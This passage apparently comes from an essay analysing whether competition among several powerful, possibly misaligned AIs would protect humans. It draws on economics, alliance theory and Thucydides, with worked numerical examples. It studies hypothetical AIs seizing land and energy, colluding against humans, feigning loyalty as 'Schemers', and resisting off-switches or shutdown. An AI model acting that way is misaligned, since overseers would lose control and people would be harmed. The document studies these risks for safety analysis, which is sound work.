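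Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

If better AI speeds up research, the leader should accelerate first and the gap should grow. METR's estimates give some support to this. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports a speed-up of only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. But METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. If progress did double in speed from here, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7.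 That seems too small to let anyone take over the world, but a few more accelerations of the same size would make the lead larger than the kind Bostrom describes.

### Whether a thousand copies are one power

Most of this evidence is about the number of companies or models, but premise 2 requires several agents with different goals. Wu's definition of competition among AIs also requires that the systems have different goals, and that none can destroy or control the others.

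Counting AI products can overstate the number of separate powers. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Counting agents can mislead even more. In an experiment at Anthropic, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days until it had one that worked. Since one model directed the subagents on a single project, it would be odd to count each as a separate power.

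Competitors can also use the same model. PYMNTS names Jump Trading and Balyasny, two financial firms, among the users of Fable 5.2. If each used it to trade against the other, copies of one model would be working for opposite sides. The copies would count as parts of two powers as long as they did what their users wanted.

If the model is misaligned, whether its copies act as one power or as rivals depends on whether each copy's goal refers to that particular copy. Suppose every copy has the goal of there being as many paperclips in the world as possible. It makes no difference to this goal which copy makes the paperclips, so each will give up its own resources, or let another copy shut it down, if that means more paperclips. The thousand copies are then one power, even if they work for a hundred different companies. If each copy's goal is instead to have paperclips in "my warehouse", the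 thousand copies are rivals even though they are identical, because the phrase means a different place for each of them.

The same distinction applies to survival, which Wu thinks many different AIs would come to value. Copies of a model may fight over the same computers if each wants to keep itself running, but they have no reason to if they only want the model to survive somewhere. AIs from different companies would also be one power, in Bostrom's sense of a singleton, if their training happened to give them the same goal for the world.

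A second copy of the same model may do little to balance the power of the first. Even if the copies had different goals, they would probably have the same weaknesses. An AI with an 80 per cent chance of defeating one copy might have nearly an 80 per cent chance of defeating five copies, because an attack that worked on the first would probably work on the rest.

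## Rivals competing for people who can change sides

Thompson makes the most developed case for premise 4, that some rival would gain from humans being treated well. His argument works as long as people can move to a rival and their work is worth more to an AI than the land and energy they use.

### Tiebout, Hirschman and Olson

Thompson credits part of the idea to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described households choosing among towns with different taxes and services. A town whose taxes were too high for the services it offered would lose residents. Tiebout assumed that households could move freely and lived on dividends, so no job tied them to a place. His towns wanted newcomers only until they reached their ideal size, then tried to keep people out.

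Social scientists usually call leaving "exit", a term from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is a weaker party's ability to leave one power and live or work under another, while voice is complaining from inside. Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compared roving bandits with a stationary one. Roving bandits compete to rob the same people, who then have no reason to invest or produce, and soon there is little left for anyone. A bandit who settles down and monopolises theft takes a share of whatever his subjects produce, as taxes. Olson called this stake in their output an encompassing interest, and thought it would lead a secure autocrat to keep the peace and provide public goods.

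Olson's story is a problem for the idea that rivalry protects people, because in it competing bandits do more harm than a single bandit with a monopoly. Thompson avoids this problem by giving each AI a monopoly on theft in its own area. His AIs compete to attract people across borders but never rob the same people at the same time. If their territories overlapped, they would be roving bandits in Olson's sense.

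### Thompson's three results

Thompson begins with humans who are still strong enough to punish an AI. The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it, but it will buy if it expects to be punished for stealing. Humans will punish it if they lose less by doing so than by tolerating the theft. Thompson then considers three situations in which humans can no longer punish the AI.

In the first, there are several equally strong AIs. Each year the local AI can trade, steal everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never bring it back. Let S be what the AI gets in a year of stealing, T what it gets from skimming, and L what it gets each year after people have left. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places on income next year compared with the same income now. Skimming for ever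 is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δL/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if

δ(S − L) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI can either skim 50 from its people every year or steal 100 once, after which some leave and it gets 20 a year from those who remain. Let δ be the value it places on a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain this year. The AI skims if δ is at least 50/80, or 0.625. At a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 500 in total and stealing only 280. If hardly anyone can leave, so that the AI still gets 45 a year after stealing, it skims only if δ is at least 0.91.

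In the second situation people can't leave, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one is far stronger than the rest. Theft still reduces the AI's later income, because ruined people produce less. Thompson finds that the AI will tax people moderately instead of stealing from them if the same inequality holds. He expects it to be patient enough to meet that condition, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. It might also commit to a fixed tax rate so that people produce more.

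Since the inequality is the same, the algebra doesn't show that rivalry makes a patient AI gentler. Thompson uses one symbol for what people lose to a skimming AI and what they lose to a taxing one, and he doesn't work out how large either loss is. Rivals make a definite difference only if the local AI is impatient and steals. People can then escape to an AI that takes less, while people with nowhere to go lose everything year after year. Even here, the rivals make no decisions in the model. Thompson assumes that the rival people escape to takes less, and suggests that it might need less zinc or be more benevolent.

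In the third situation an AI has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson, who studied producers in late precolonial west central Africa in *Trading with Bandits* (2007). These producers dealt with middlemen strong enough to rob them. According to Leeson (2005), the producers sold on credit and kept few goods that anyone could steal. A middleman who had travelled a long way to plunder a village found little to take, so he did better by paying up front for goods the villagers would make later.

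In Thompson's model, humans likewise produce only enough to live on until the AI pays in advance. The AI pays if β, its discount factor for the wait, is at least I/E, where I is what it gains by ignoring humans and E is what the goods are worth to it. If I is 6 and E is 10, it pays when β is at least 0.6. Thompson considers this the worst of the three situations for humans. But in his payoffs, humans facing a patient AI get the full gains from trade, which looks better than paying tax forever.

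Refusing to work lets people withhold only goods that don't exist yet. If an AI wants the ore under a village, the villagers can't protect it by going on strike.

### What rivals would bid

A simple auction shows how much the AI would take from people, which Thompson's model leaves out. Suppose a group of people produces things that an AI would otherwise have to spend 100 a year to get. They use land and energy worth 30 a year to an AI for other purposes. They would lose the equivalent of 20 a year by moving to a rival.

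A rival gains by admitting these people if it can take more than 30 from them. If several rivals want them, they will undercut one another until each offers to take only about 30, which would leave the people with 70, or 50 after the cost of moving. To keep them, the AI that rules them now must therefore leave them at least 50, so it can take at most 50.

A lone AI faces no such limit. If people need 10 to live on and would keep working for that, it could take 90, though it would probably take somewhat less, for the reason Olson gives. Having rivals is therefore worth up to 40 a year to these people, but the benefit shrinks as their output loses value.

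| Value of what humans produce | Left to them by a lone AI | Left to them by an AI with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | Nothing, since it wants the land more | Nothing, for the same reason |

When people's output is worth 60, rivalry no longer helps them, because those who moved would end up with 10, the same amount a lone AI would leave them. Below 40, an AI cannot both feed people and get 30 from them. At 25, no AI gains by hosting them, however many rivals there are, because even taking all their output would not make up for the land and energy. So in this example premise 5 fails first, when the gain becomes too small to change anything, and premise 4 fails later.

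### Whether people could leave

An AI with rivals has a reason to stop people leaving. In the example, it could take 90 instead of 50 if they couldn't leave, so a wall would be worth up to 40 a year to it. East Germany built one in 1961 because so many of its people were going west. Thompson's humans decide to flee only after they see the AI steal, but an AI that was planning to steal could close the border first. Timing also mattered in Greece, where Brasidas offered a city mild terms while it could still refuse them.

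People also have to take something valuable with them. Thompson describes flight as moving part of humanity's capacity to produce zinc, but people can take only their skills and perhaps some equipment, not the mine. If the local AI mainly wants the ore, it may prefer that they leave. Leeson says the middlemen were stronger than the producers mainly because they were more mobile and controlled the producers' access to guns. An AI that can copy itself to another continent in an afternoon would have a similar advantage in mobility over people trying to leave.

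Rivalry can also make the local AI less patient. Olson argued that an autocrat who expects a short reign will confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes he could collect on it in the time he has left. An AI that might lose its territory to a rival has the same incentive. If its discount factor is 0.95 and it has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything, it will behave as if the factor were about 0.90, which is low enough to make it steal in the earlier example where hardly anyone could leave. Where more people could leave, the yearly risk would have to be about 35 per cent for it to steal. In this model, humans benefit from rivals that compete for people and leave each other's territory alone, but rivals that may attack at any time could be worse for them than a monopolist.

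For similar reasons, Thompson warns against the proposal to give AIs only short-term preferences, which some researchers hope would make them less inclined to seize power or resist being switched off. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to preserve anything for later.

Human rulers have not always acted as Olson's theory predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the theory treats a dictator as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit. The objection may apply less to a paperclip-maximising AI, which has no ideology to impose on its subjects and wants only what they produce. It applies fully to an AI-human bloc whose leaders have an ideology to impose.

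### Whether a rival would take them in

Thompson's model doesn't require rivals to open their borders. In the auction they do so because newcomers are profitable, but people could differ widely from the average output of 100. Suppose half the people produce 180 each and the other half 20, and each person uses resources worth 30. Rivals would compete for the first half and refuse the second. The local AI would then have to offer good terms to the productive half, and would profit by getting rid of the rest.

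The productive half could protect the others by refusing to stay, or to move anywhere, without them. That would take much solidarity, because each of them could do better by leaving on their own. Parents among them would presumably insist on bringing their children, but it is less clear that they would insist on bringing strangers.

If the AIs agreed to send back anyone who fled, that would end the competition as surely as a wall that kept people in. Thompson lists collusion as one condition under which his first result fails. The rulers would gain collectively from such an agreement, but any one of them could do better by breaking it and taking in productive people. Thebes similarly took in the Athenian exiles against Sparta's orders.

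### Comparative advantage

All of this assumes that human work remains worth having. Thompson argues in a footnote that it would. A superintelligence might be better than humans at mining zinc, but if it could use the same computing power to design nanomachines, it would gain more by leaving the mining to humans.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, give the fullest version of this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs could get what they want from each other by trading. In their game, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and each round of trade is worth 3 to each side, so trading is worth more than attacking if it lasts at least 1,667 rounds.

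They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But with discounting, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9994 per round. For a less patient AI, no number of rounds would be enough. If a round lasts a day, the AI has to value next year's income at about 80 per cent of today's, which seems plausible enough. If a round lasts a year, it needs extraordinary patience.

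Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs will probably become better than humans at every task they care about, though perhaps later than people expect, because training data may be hard to find for some jobs and human hands may stay useful for delicate work. Once AIs are better at all these tasks, humans would have to rely on comparative advantage, which means giving up less to do a task than someone else would.

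In one of their examples, Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

Their AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could use its chips to control robots that maintain its servers, but it would rather use them to find primes, and there are always more to find however clever it becomes. So it offers humans something in return for doing the maintenance, perhaps the formula for a vaccine.

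The argument requires that the AI be short of some resource that humans don't use much of, and that it have something valuable to do with every extra unit. A shortage of chips would suit humans well, since they don't need chips to survive. If the AI lacks energy, Salib and Goldstein concede that its incentive would be to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark."

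Humans could also trade land and other resources that AIs want, whatever human labour is worth. But Salib and Goldstein point out that this gives AIs a reason for peace only until they have bought everything. In a footnote, they suggest that humans might make the peace last longer with a "dead hand" system that would destroy valuable resources if AIs took over.

### Land and energy without labour

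A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, which discusses Salib and Goldstein's paper, replies that an AI does not have a fixed size. A person who wants to find primes can do only so much work in a day, so they gain by letting someone else grow the food. But an AI can run more copies of itself, so it will compare the human worker with the additional machines it could run on the same resources.

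Suppose a technician's daily work saves the AI chip time worth 5, and the technician's food, housing and power use up resources worth 3. The AI gains 2 by hiring the technician. Once it can build enough chips to halve the price of chip time, the same work saves it only 2.5, but the technician still costs 3. The technician may still have a comparative advantage in maintenance, but nobody will pay a living wage for that work.

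The economist David Ricardo's classic example of comparative advantage assumes that people can feed themselves and keep what they own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* recounts the example, in which England needs 220 hours of work to make its own cloth and wine, but only 200 if it specialises in cloth and buys its wine from Portugal. If Portugal stops trading, England has to work 20 more hours but still has its land. Humans living under a superintelligence would have no guarantee of keeping theirs, because an AI might want the land even if it didn't want to trade.

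Wages can fall a long way even in models where people keep their jobs. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that combine human and AI workers. In one of its simulations, the arrival of AI cuts specialists' wages by 30 per cent and coordinators' by 46 per cent without reducing employment. Humans stay competitive by accepting lower wages, but no lower than they could get elsewhere. The 10 that people need to live on sets a similar floor in the auction.

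*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues the opposing case, that humans differ from the horses that engines replaced. It gives three reasons: humans and AIs are not perfect substitutes, people can use new technology to become more productive, and humans will own the AIs and spend the profits on things that other humans make. The last reason doesn't apply to a misaligned superintelligence that nobody controls. Salib and Goldstein's hope that human services could become a larger share of the economy as other goods get cheaper has a similar weakness. It depends on buyers who want those services, and an AI that wants to make paperclips would have no use for services such as haircuts.

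The first reason, imperfect substitution, is harder to dismiss and could keep human work valuable for years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds that humans' remaining advantages are in physical work and in tasks whose results are hard to measure, but describes both as shrinking because AI is also making more things measurable.

How long rivals have reason to compete for people may depend on which resource runs short. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that computing power will stay scarce compared with human labour. Chip designers can fit at most about 140 times as many transistors into the same space before the transistors reach the width of an atom, and data centres need land and electricity. A shortage of chips makes human work more valuable, but a shortage of land or electricity makes humans more expensive to keep. An AI that learns to build its own chip factories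 would end the shortage of chips and create a shortage of land or electricity.

Rivalry may speed up that change. An AI that is afraid of falling behind has a strong reason to build chips, power stations and robots quickly, and all of them make humans easier to replace. A benevolent AI could still host the people whose output is worth only 25, but after feeding them it would give up at least 15 a year that its competitors were using. It might accept the loss if the people were useful in some other way, for instance as allies against those competitors.

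## Alliances between humans and an AI protector

People whose work is worth little to an AI might still be worth protecting if they could help it against a rival. But human help would probably decide a contest between AIs only if the AIs were almost evenly matched. After the contest, the winner would have little reason to keep its promises to humans unless it cared about them anyway.

### Wu's three scenarios

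Wu considers a worst case, a best case and a case in between, and concludes that humans would be better off with many AIs than with one in all three.

In the worst case, no AI cares about humans. The AIs use people as slaves at first. Once they no longer need them, they ignore famine and disease among them and kill any who get in the way. A lone AI would do the same. Wu thinks several AIs would be less likely than one to wipe out humans, because one of them might expect human extinction to help its rivals more than itself, and would therefore interfere. Suppose an AI could gain land by clearing people off it. A rival that worries about falling behind has a reason to stop this, even if it places no value on the people. But it could also keep up by clearing the people off its own land, which is probably easier than starting a fight.

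Wu also expects AIs to deal with one another before they deal with humans, who could use the time to recover some strength in secret. Melos had a similar respite while Athens was fighting Sparta, but the Athenians later returned.

In the best case, all the AIs want to help, and the danger is that one of them misunderstands what people want. For example, an AI that tried to make everyone happy might keep them permanently drugged. If there were several AIs, they could agree on rules with humans in advance, and then punish or shut down any AI that broke the rules. This works only if the other AIs don't make the same mistake, and AIs that learned from similar data might well make it.

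In the middle case, some AIs support humans and others oppose them. Humans ally with the supportive AIs, even if these are not fully aligned, and fight the ones that want to remove humanity. They also try to convert the AIs that are only partly on their side. Wu admits that "bad endings are probable" but thinks having a choice is better than having none.

This comparison is a little unfair to the lone AI, which in the middle case gives human interests some weight. Suppose it would leave humans with 40 per cent of what they could hope for, while an alliance would bring them everything if it won and nothing if it lost. The alliance gives humans a better expected outcome only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent, and Wu doesn't estimate that chance. People may value having a choice for its own sake, but having one doesn't necessarily make them safer.

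### How a small party can tip a vote

A more specific case for human allies appears in a reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI. The reader argues that human support could decide which of two AIs won a conflict, even if both were too strong for humans to defeat.

The reader also points out that having more AIs raises both the chance that at least one is well aligned and the chance that at least one is badly aligned. If each of five AIs has an independent 20 per cent chance of being well aligned, there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one is, but only about a 0.03 per cent chance that all five are. Humans would therefore almost certainly need the well-aligned AIs to defeat the badly aligned ones or hold them off.

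The tipping claim is easiest to test with a vote in which a side needs more than 50 of 100 votes to win. Suppose two AIs have 49 votes each and humans have 2. None of the three can win alone, but any two can win together, so the humans are as powerful as either AI.

The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, gives the same result. A party's index is the fraction of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which that party's arrival brings the total above 50. Three parties can join in six orders, and here the second to join always brings the total above 50. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a third of the power.

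| Votes held by the AIs | Votes held by humans | Humans' share of voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 49 and 49 | 2 | One third |
| 50 and 48 | 2 | One sixth |
| 55 and 43 | 2 | None |
| 33, 33 and 33 | 1 | None |

An AI with 55 votes wins whatever anyone else does. When three AIs have 33 votes each, any two of them can win without humans, while an AI allied only with humans has 34 votes, too few to win.

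With two AIs, humans have some power only if the gap between the AIs' votes is no bigger than the humans' vote, which is a demanding condition. If votes were proportional to capability and one AI was 1.7 times as capable as the other, which is the gap a three-month lead gives today, humans would need about a fifth of all the votes to have any power.

Even if two AIs hold 49% of the power each and humans hold the other 2%, the AIs can ally with each other and leave humans out. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives the example of a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonising nations against each other. He offers to show one nation where to find resources and to lead its rival into a trap. But the nations talk to each other far more often than to him, so both learn of the scheme, and the nation he meant to betray makes a counter-offer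 he cannot match.

### Why a war may not behave like a vote

A slightly stronger side in a war is only slightly more likely to win, whereas 51 votes always beat 49. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total power. If two AIs have 49 per cent each and humans have 2, the AI that humans join has a 51 per cent chance of winning, instead of the 49 per cent it would have if they joined its rival. If the AIs have 55 and 43 per cent, humans can raise the weaker one's chance from 43 to 45 per cent. Human support adds two percentage points in both cases, but in a vote it would decide the first contest and not affect the result of the second.

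Early help from humans could have a large effect on a war between AIs if small advantages grow, for instance because an AI can use the computers it captures to capture more.

An alliance can be stronger or weaker than the sum of its members. A few people inside a city can be more useful than an army outside it, as the Athenians found when the quarrelling citizens of Mende let them in. Technicians who could switch off a rival's data centre might be as useful, but only until the rival had robots to do their work. Other allies weaken the side they join, because they need defending or because the enemy can trick them into revealing plans.

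Humans also have to choose the right AI. Every AI would have a reason to claim that it cared about humans, and Wu warns of "Schemers" that only pretend to serve them. Suppose two AIs are fighting, only one of them is sincere, and each has 49 per cent of the power, with humans holding the other 2 per cent. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power. If humans always identified the sincere AI, their help would raise its chance of winning to 51 per cent. If they guessed right 60 per cent of the time, its chance would be 50.2 per cent, hardly better than the 50 per cent it would have if they stayed out.

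Humans might misjudge an AI protector's strength as well as its sincerity. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a test into its odds of winning a war. Without a way to measure the gap in strength between two AIs, humans can't tell whether their support would close it.

### Whether friendly AIs would band together

Humans might not need to be strong enough to decide the outcome themselves if several AIs allied with them. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned AIs would have more or less random goals, and so would be at odds with one another as well as with humans. AIs that partly shared human interests would have those interests in common, which could serve as a Schelling point, an obvious basis for an alliance. The misaligned AIs might then form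 an opposing alliance out of necessity.

The commenter compares these alliances to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and expects the Axis powers would have fought each other if they had won. The Soviet Union doesn't fit the comparison well, because it was a dictatorship throughout but made a pact with Germany in 1939 and fought alongside the democracies from 1941. A misaligned AI might likewise join whichever side offered it more, including the human-friendly side, and would expect its reward after victory.

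Partly aligned AIs may also each value different things that humans care about. One might value human happiness enough to drug people, while another might value their freedom. They could still agree to keep humans alive, and that may be enough to keep the AIs allied during a war.

It is less clear that the friendly AIs would win. An AI that avoids harming people has fewer options in a fight, since it can't release a plague or turn all the farmland over to power stations. If two out of five equally capable AIs were friendly, they would start with 40 per cent of the power and fewer ways to use it. On the commenter's argument, they would have a better chance mainly if the other three couldn't cooperate.

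### Abandonment and entrapment

An alliance also depends on whether the allies keep their promises. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder writes that allies fear both abandonment, in which a partner fails to help in a crisis, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a war over something they don't care about. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, because a firm promise of support reassures an ally but may also make it reckless.

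An AI protector would mainly have to worry about entrapment, since the people it protected might provoke its rival and draw it into a conflict. Humans would have to worry both that the AI might desert them and that it might start a war over computing hardware where they live. Scione suffered both entrapment and desertion, because the Spartan general Brasidas drew its people into the war and Sparta then left them to the Athenians.

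Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* examines how states manage the two risks through precise treaties and shared institutions. An AI might, for instance, promise to defend a particular region unless its people attacked first. That would limit the AI's risk of entrapment but also show the rival exactly where the protection ended.

States often break such promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) estimates that they fulfil alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extends the data to 1816–2003 and finds only 50 per cent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) uses updated data and different coding rules and finds about two-thirds.

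These figures cover only cases where war broke out, so they may make alliances look less reliable than they are. Aggressors tend to avoid countries whose allies seem certain to help, so alliances that work well are often never tested.

The political scientists Nieman and Gibler, in a guest post for Political Violence at a Glance, write that allies are more likely to break their commitments in riskier environments. After accounting for that risk, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other governments. A war between superintelligences would presumably be an extremely risky environment. States also keep some promises because they expect to need the same allies again. A superintelligence would have less of this incentive if it expected to need humans less each year.

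### When a protector would fight

A protector that weighs costs and benefits will help its client only if

rise in the client's chance of survival × value of the client + reputation gained > cost of helping.

An AI that is indifferent to humans values them only for what it can get from them. In the earlier auction, an AI with rivals gained at most 20 a year from keeping people, after allowing for the land and energy they used. At a discount factor of 0.9, that makes them worth at most 200 in total. A lone AI gained up to 60 a year, which would make the same people worth up to 600. Competition therefore gets people better terms but also gives their ruler less reason to fight for them. A rival that attracted them by taking only enough to cover the land and energy would lose nothing by letting them go.

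Suppose that defending these people would cost 100, and that an AI that cares about humans values their survival at an extra 1,000.

| Protector | Rise in chance of survival | Value of the people | Reputation gained | Total benefit | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI | 30 points | 200 | 10 | 70 | No |
| Indifferent AI that wants more followers | 30 points | 200 | 60 | 120 | Yes |
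| AI that cares | 30 points | 1,200 | 10 | 370 | Yes |
| AI that cares but can do little | 5 points | 1,200 | 10 | 70 | No |

The last row resembles the Athenian envoys' argument that Sparta could not save Melos even if it tried. An AI that cares about humans may also have more to lose by fighting. If retaliation would hurt other people it values, and it counts that harm as a loss of 300, its total loss from helping rises to 400 and it stays out.

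Concern for its reputation can lead even an indifferent AI to help humans, but only if others whose trust it wants are watching. The Melians made this argument when they told the Athenians that Sparta would lose its friends' trust if it abandoned Melos. An AI that already had all the human followers it wanted would gain little from rescuing one more group.

A protector can sometimes prevent an attack without fighting. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) describes defensive alliances as meant to deter attacks as well as defeat them. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by seizing some people if the protector stayed out, and lose 30 if the protector fought. The rival will attack only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 25 per cent, so a protector that keeps its word half the time is reliable enough. If the rival stands to gain 30 and lose only 10, the protector has to be at least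 75 per cent reliable. A strong but unreliable protector can therefore deter small seizures and still fail to prevent the seizure of something valuable.

### Promises when power is shifting

Goldstein uses a standard model to explain why growing AI power would make a bargain with humans hard to keep. In the model, two sides either divide a pot of resources or fight over it, and war destroys part of the pot. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, each can expect 40 per cent of the original pot from fighting. Both sides do better under any division that gives each of them more than that.

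A bargain between humans and an AI protector is less stable when one side is getting stronger. An AI that expects to improve can demand better terms later, and humans know this when they make the deal. The humans may therefore prefer to fight while they still have a chance, or the AI may strike first because it expects them to attack.

Goldstein writes about conflict between AIs and humanity, but the reasoning also applies to humans and an AI that protects them. Suppose the protector and its people share 100 units in each of two years. The people run the AI's power stations, which gives them a 25 per cent chance of winning a fight this year. War would destroy 20 units each year, and the winner would keep the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 units to the people over the two years. By next year the AI will have robots in the power stations, so the people's chance of winning will have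 fallen to 1 per cent and they will have to accept about 1 unit. The AI can still keep the peace by giving them at least 39 units this year.

If the people's chance this year is 75 per cent, fighting now is worth 120 to them. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's 100, they would end up with only about 101, so no promise it could make would be worth as much to them as fighting. Large, sudden shifts are therefore the most dangerous. Goldstein thinks AI could produce them, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and because AIs may learn to improve themselves.

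Payment in advance is worth more to people than a promise, as the African producers who dealt with stronger middlemen understood. But the most valuable thing humans could ask for is a lasting way to resist the AI, such as an off-switch. As Goldstein points out, a deal over an off-switch would itself shift power, so compromise is unusually hard to reach.

He limits his model to AIs of roughly human-level power. He thinks it does not apply to AIs dramatically stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting, and he compares them to people who step on anthills. An alliance with a superintelligence would probably have to rest on terms that humans secured before the AI became superintelligent.

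If humans are about to join one AI, its rival may attack before their help takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances among states rarely provoke wars of this kind. In their model, the allies can prevent an attack by offering their enemy concessions that make up for its expected loss of power. Such a deal is possible only if the alliance adds limited power or takes effect slowly. Humans might add too little power to alarm a superintelligence, but then they would also be of little use to their protector.

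People can trust the protector's promise most while its rival survives, because they may still be able to change sides. If they help the protector win outright, it becomes a singleton, with no rival left for them to join. They would do better to support the weaker AI and stop before it won. However, with 2 per cent of the power, they could keep the two AIs balanced only if the AIs were already almost equal.

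### Humans as hostages

An AI that cares about people gives its rivals a way to pressure it. If it values a group of people at 1,200 units, a rival that captured them could demand nearly that much for their return, even if the rival had no use for them as workers.

Athens used prisoners in this way. According to Thucydides, it threatened to kill the Spartans it had captured at Sphacteria if Sparta invaded its territory again. The threat restrained Sparta because it valued these men. It valued the people of Scione less, and abandoned them in a peace it made partly to get the prisoners back.

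Being a hostage could keep some people alive. In the auction, an AI lost at least 15 a year by hosting people whose output was worth only 25, so an indifferent AI would clear them off the land. If it could get a ransom of 20 a year for keeping them safe, it would let them live. But it might also hurt some of them to show it was serious, or capture more people to increase the ransom.

Rivals would have no incentive to take human hostages if they believed that the protector would never make concessions to free them. An AI that cares about people would find this policy hard to keep, because refusing could mean watching them die. It would also have to decide how much concern to show. If it shows that it values people highly, rivals are more likely to believe that it will defend them, but they will also demand more for any hostages they take.

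### AIs that serve different groups of people

Some AIs may serve particular groups of people, such as the owners of a company or the citizens of a country. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI that scores each possible outcome by how much its owners value it:

score = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ.

Here u₁ is the value the first owner places on the outcome, and c₁ is that owner's weight, which might be their share of the company. The weights add up to 1. People who own no part of the AI don't appear in the sum.

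Suppose an AI has two owners and weights their preferences at 0.6 and 0.4. A plan worth 10 to each owner scores 10, even if an outsider would lose 1,000. If the owner with the larger weight dislikes harming the outsider enough to value the plan at minus 10, the score falls to minus 2 and the AI rejects it. The outsider's safety depends entirely on how the owners feel, so an AI that perfectly obeys selfish owners is as indifferent to everyone else as a misaligned AI would be.

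The owners, by contrast, belong to the rival powers, as the citizens of Athens and Sparta did, and their AI's purpose is to defend them. They could still suffer badly in a war, and Hibbard suggests that their AIs might therefore cooperate to protect them, perhaps by negotiating one set of goals for all the owners. Those goals would still give outsiders no weight unless the owners wanted them to. Hibbard considers prohibiting actions that would harm any human too much, but expects such limits to be difficult to enforce on several competing AIs.

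*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* compares a world with several human-directed AIs to the nuclear stand-off, which has had only nine participants so far. The existing AIs and the people who direct them could keep their number small by watching everyone else. This might reduce the risk of war, but it would stop outsiders from ever building an AI to represent them.

People could also lose their place in a bloc. Hibbard warns that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Leaders who need their citizens' help today may promise them a share in the AI, and then be tempted to break that promise, as a protector might be when its power grows.

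Only people outside every bloc would be in Melos's position. If every government had a powerful AI that served all its citizens, hardly anyone might be outside. If the AIs served only the shareholders of a few companies, most of humanity would be. Outsiders might have friends and relatives in a bloc, which could make its members more willing to help them. But human sympathy is unreliable protection. The Athenian assembly spared most of Mytilene's people after reconsidering overnight, but eleven years later it voted for the expedition to Melos.

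## Rules among powerful AIs that might cover humans

Humans might be safer than the Melians were even if no AI valued them as workers, allies or friends. Rival AIs would need some way to settle disputes, such as a law of property, and that law might protect people too. This would work only if excluding humans from the law disadvantaged the AIs in some way.

### The Melian appeal to a common protection

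The Melians made an early version of this argument. In Thucydides, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, so the Melians have to appeal to Athens' interests. They defend a custom that lets people in danger appeal to what is fair, and even benefit from arguments that are not strictly valid. They call this custom a "common protection" and say Athens has as much reason as anyone to preserve it, because Athens would face the heaviest vengeance if it fell.

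Put as a calculation, a selfish power should respect the custom if

chance of falling × rise in its chance of mercy × value of mercy > gain from breaking the custom.

Suppose Athens would gain 5 by destroying Melos, has a 20 per cent chance of falling, and values being shown mercy if it falls at 100. If sparing Melos would raise its chance of receiving that mercy from 50 to 90 per cent, the custom of mercy is worth 8 to Athens, and it should spare Melos. If its chance of falling is only 10 per cent, the custom is worth 4, and Athens gains more by destroying Melos. A power that is sure it will never fall has no reason of this kind to spare anyone.

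The envoys didn't claim to be sure of that, but they expected Sparta to be merciful whatever Athens did to Melos, and it later was. So the custom can fail to restrain even a power that eventually falls.

A superintelligence that feared defeat would hope for mercy from another AI, which would have no wish to avenge humans. The victor would care how the loser had treated humans only if AIs applied the same rules to humans as to each other.

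### Hanson's comparison with retirement

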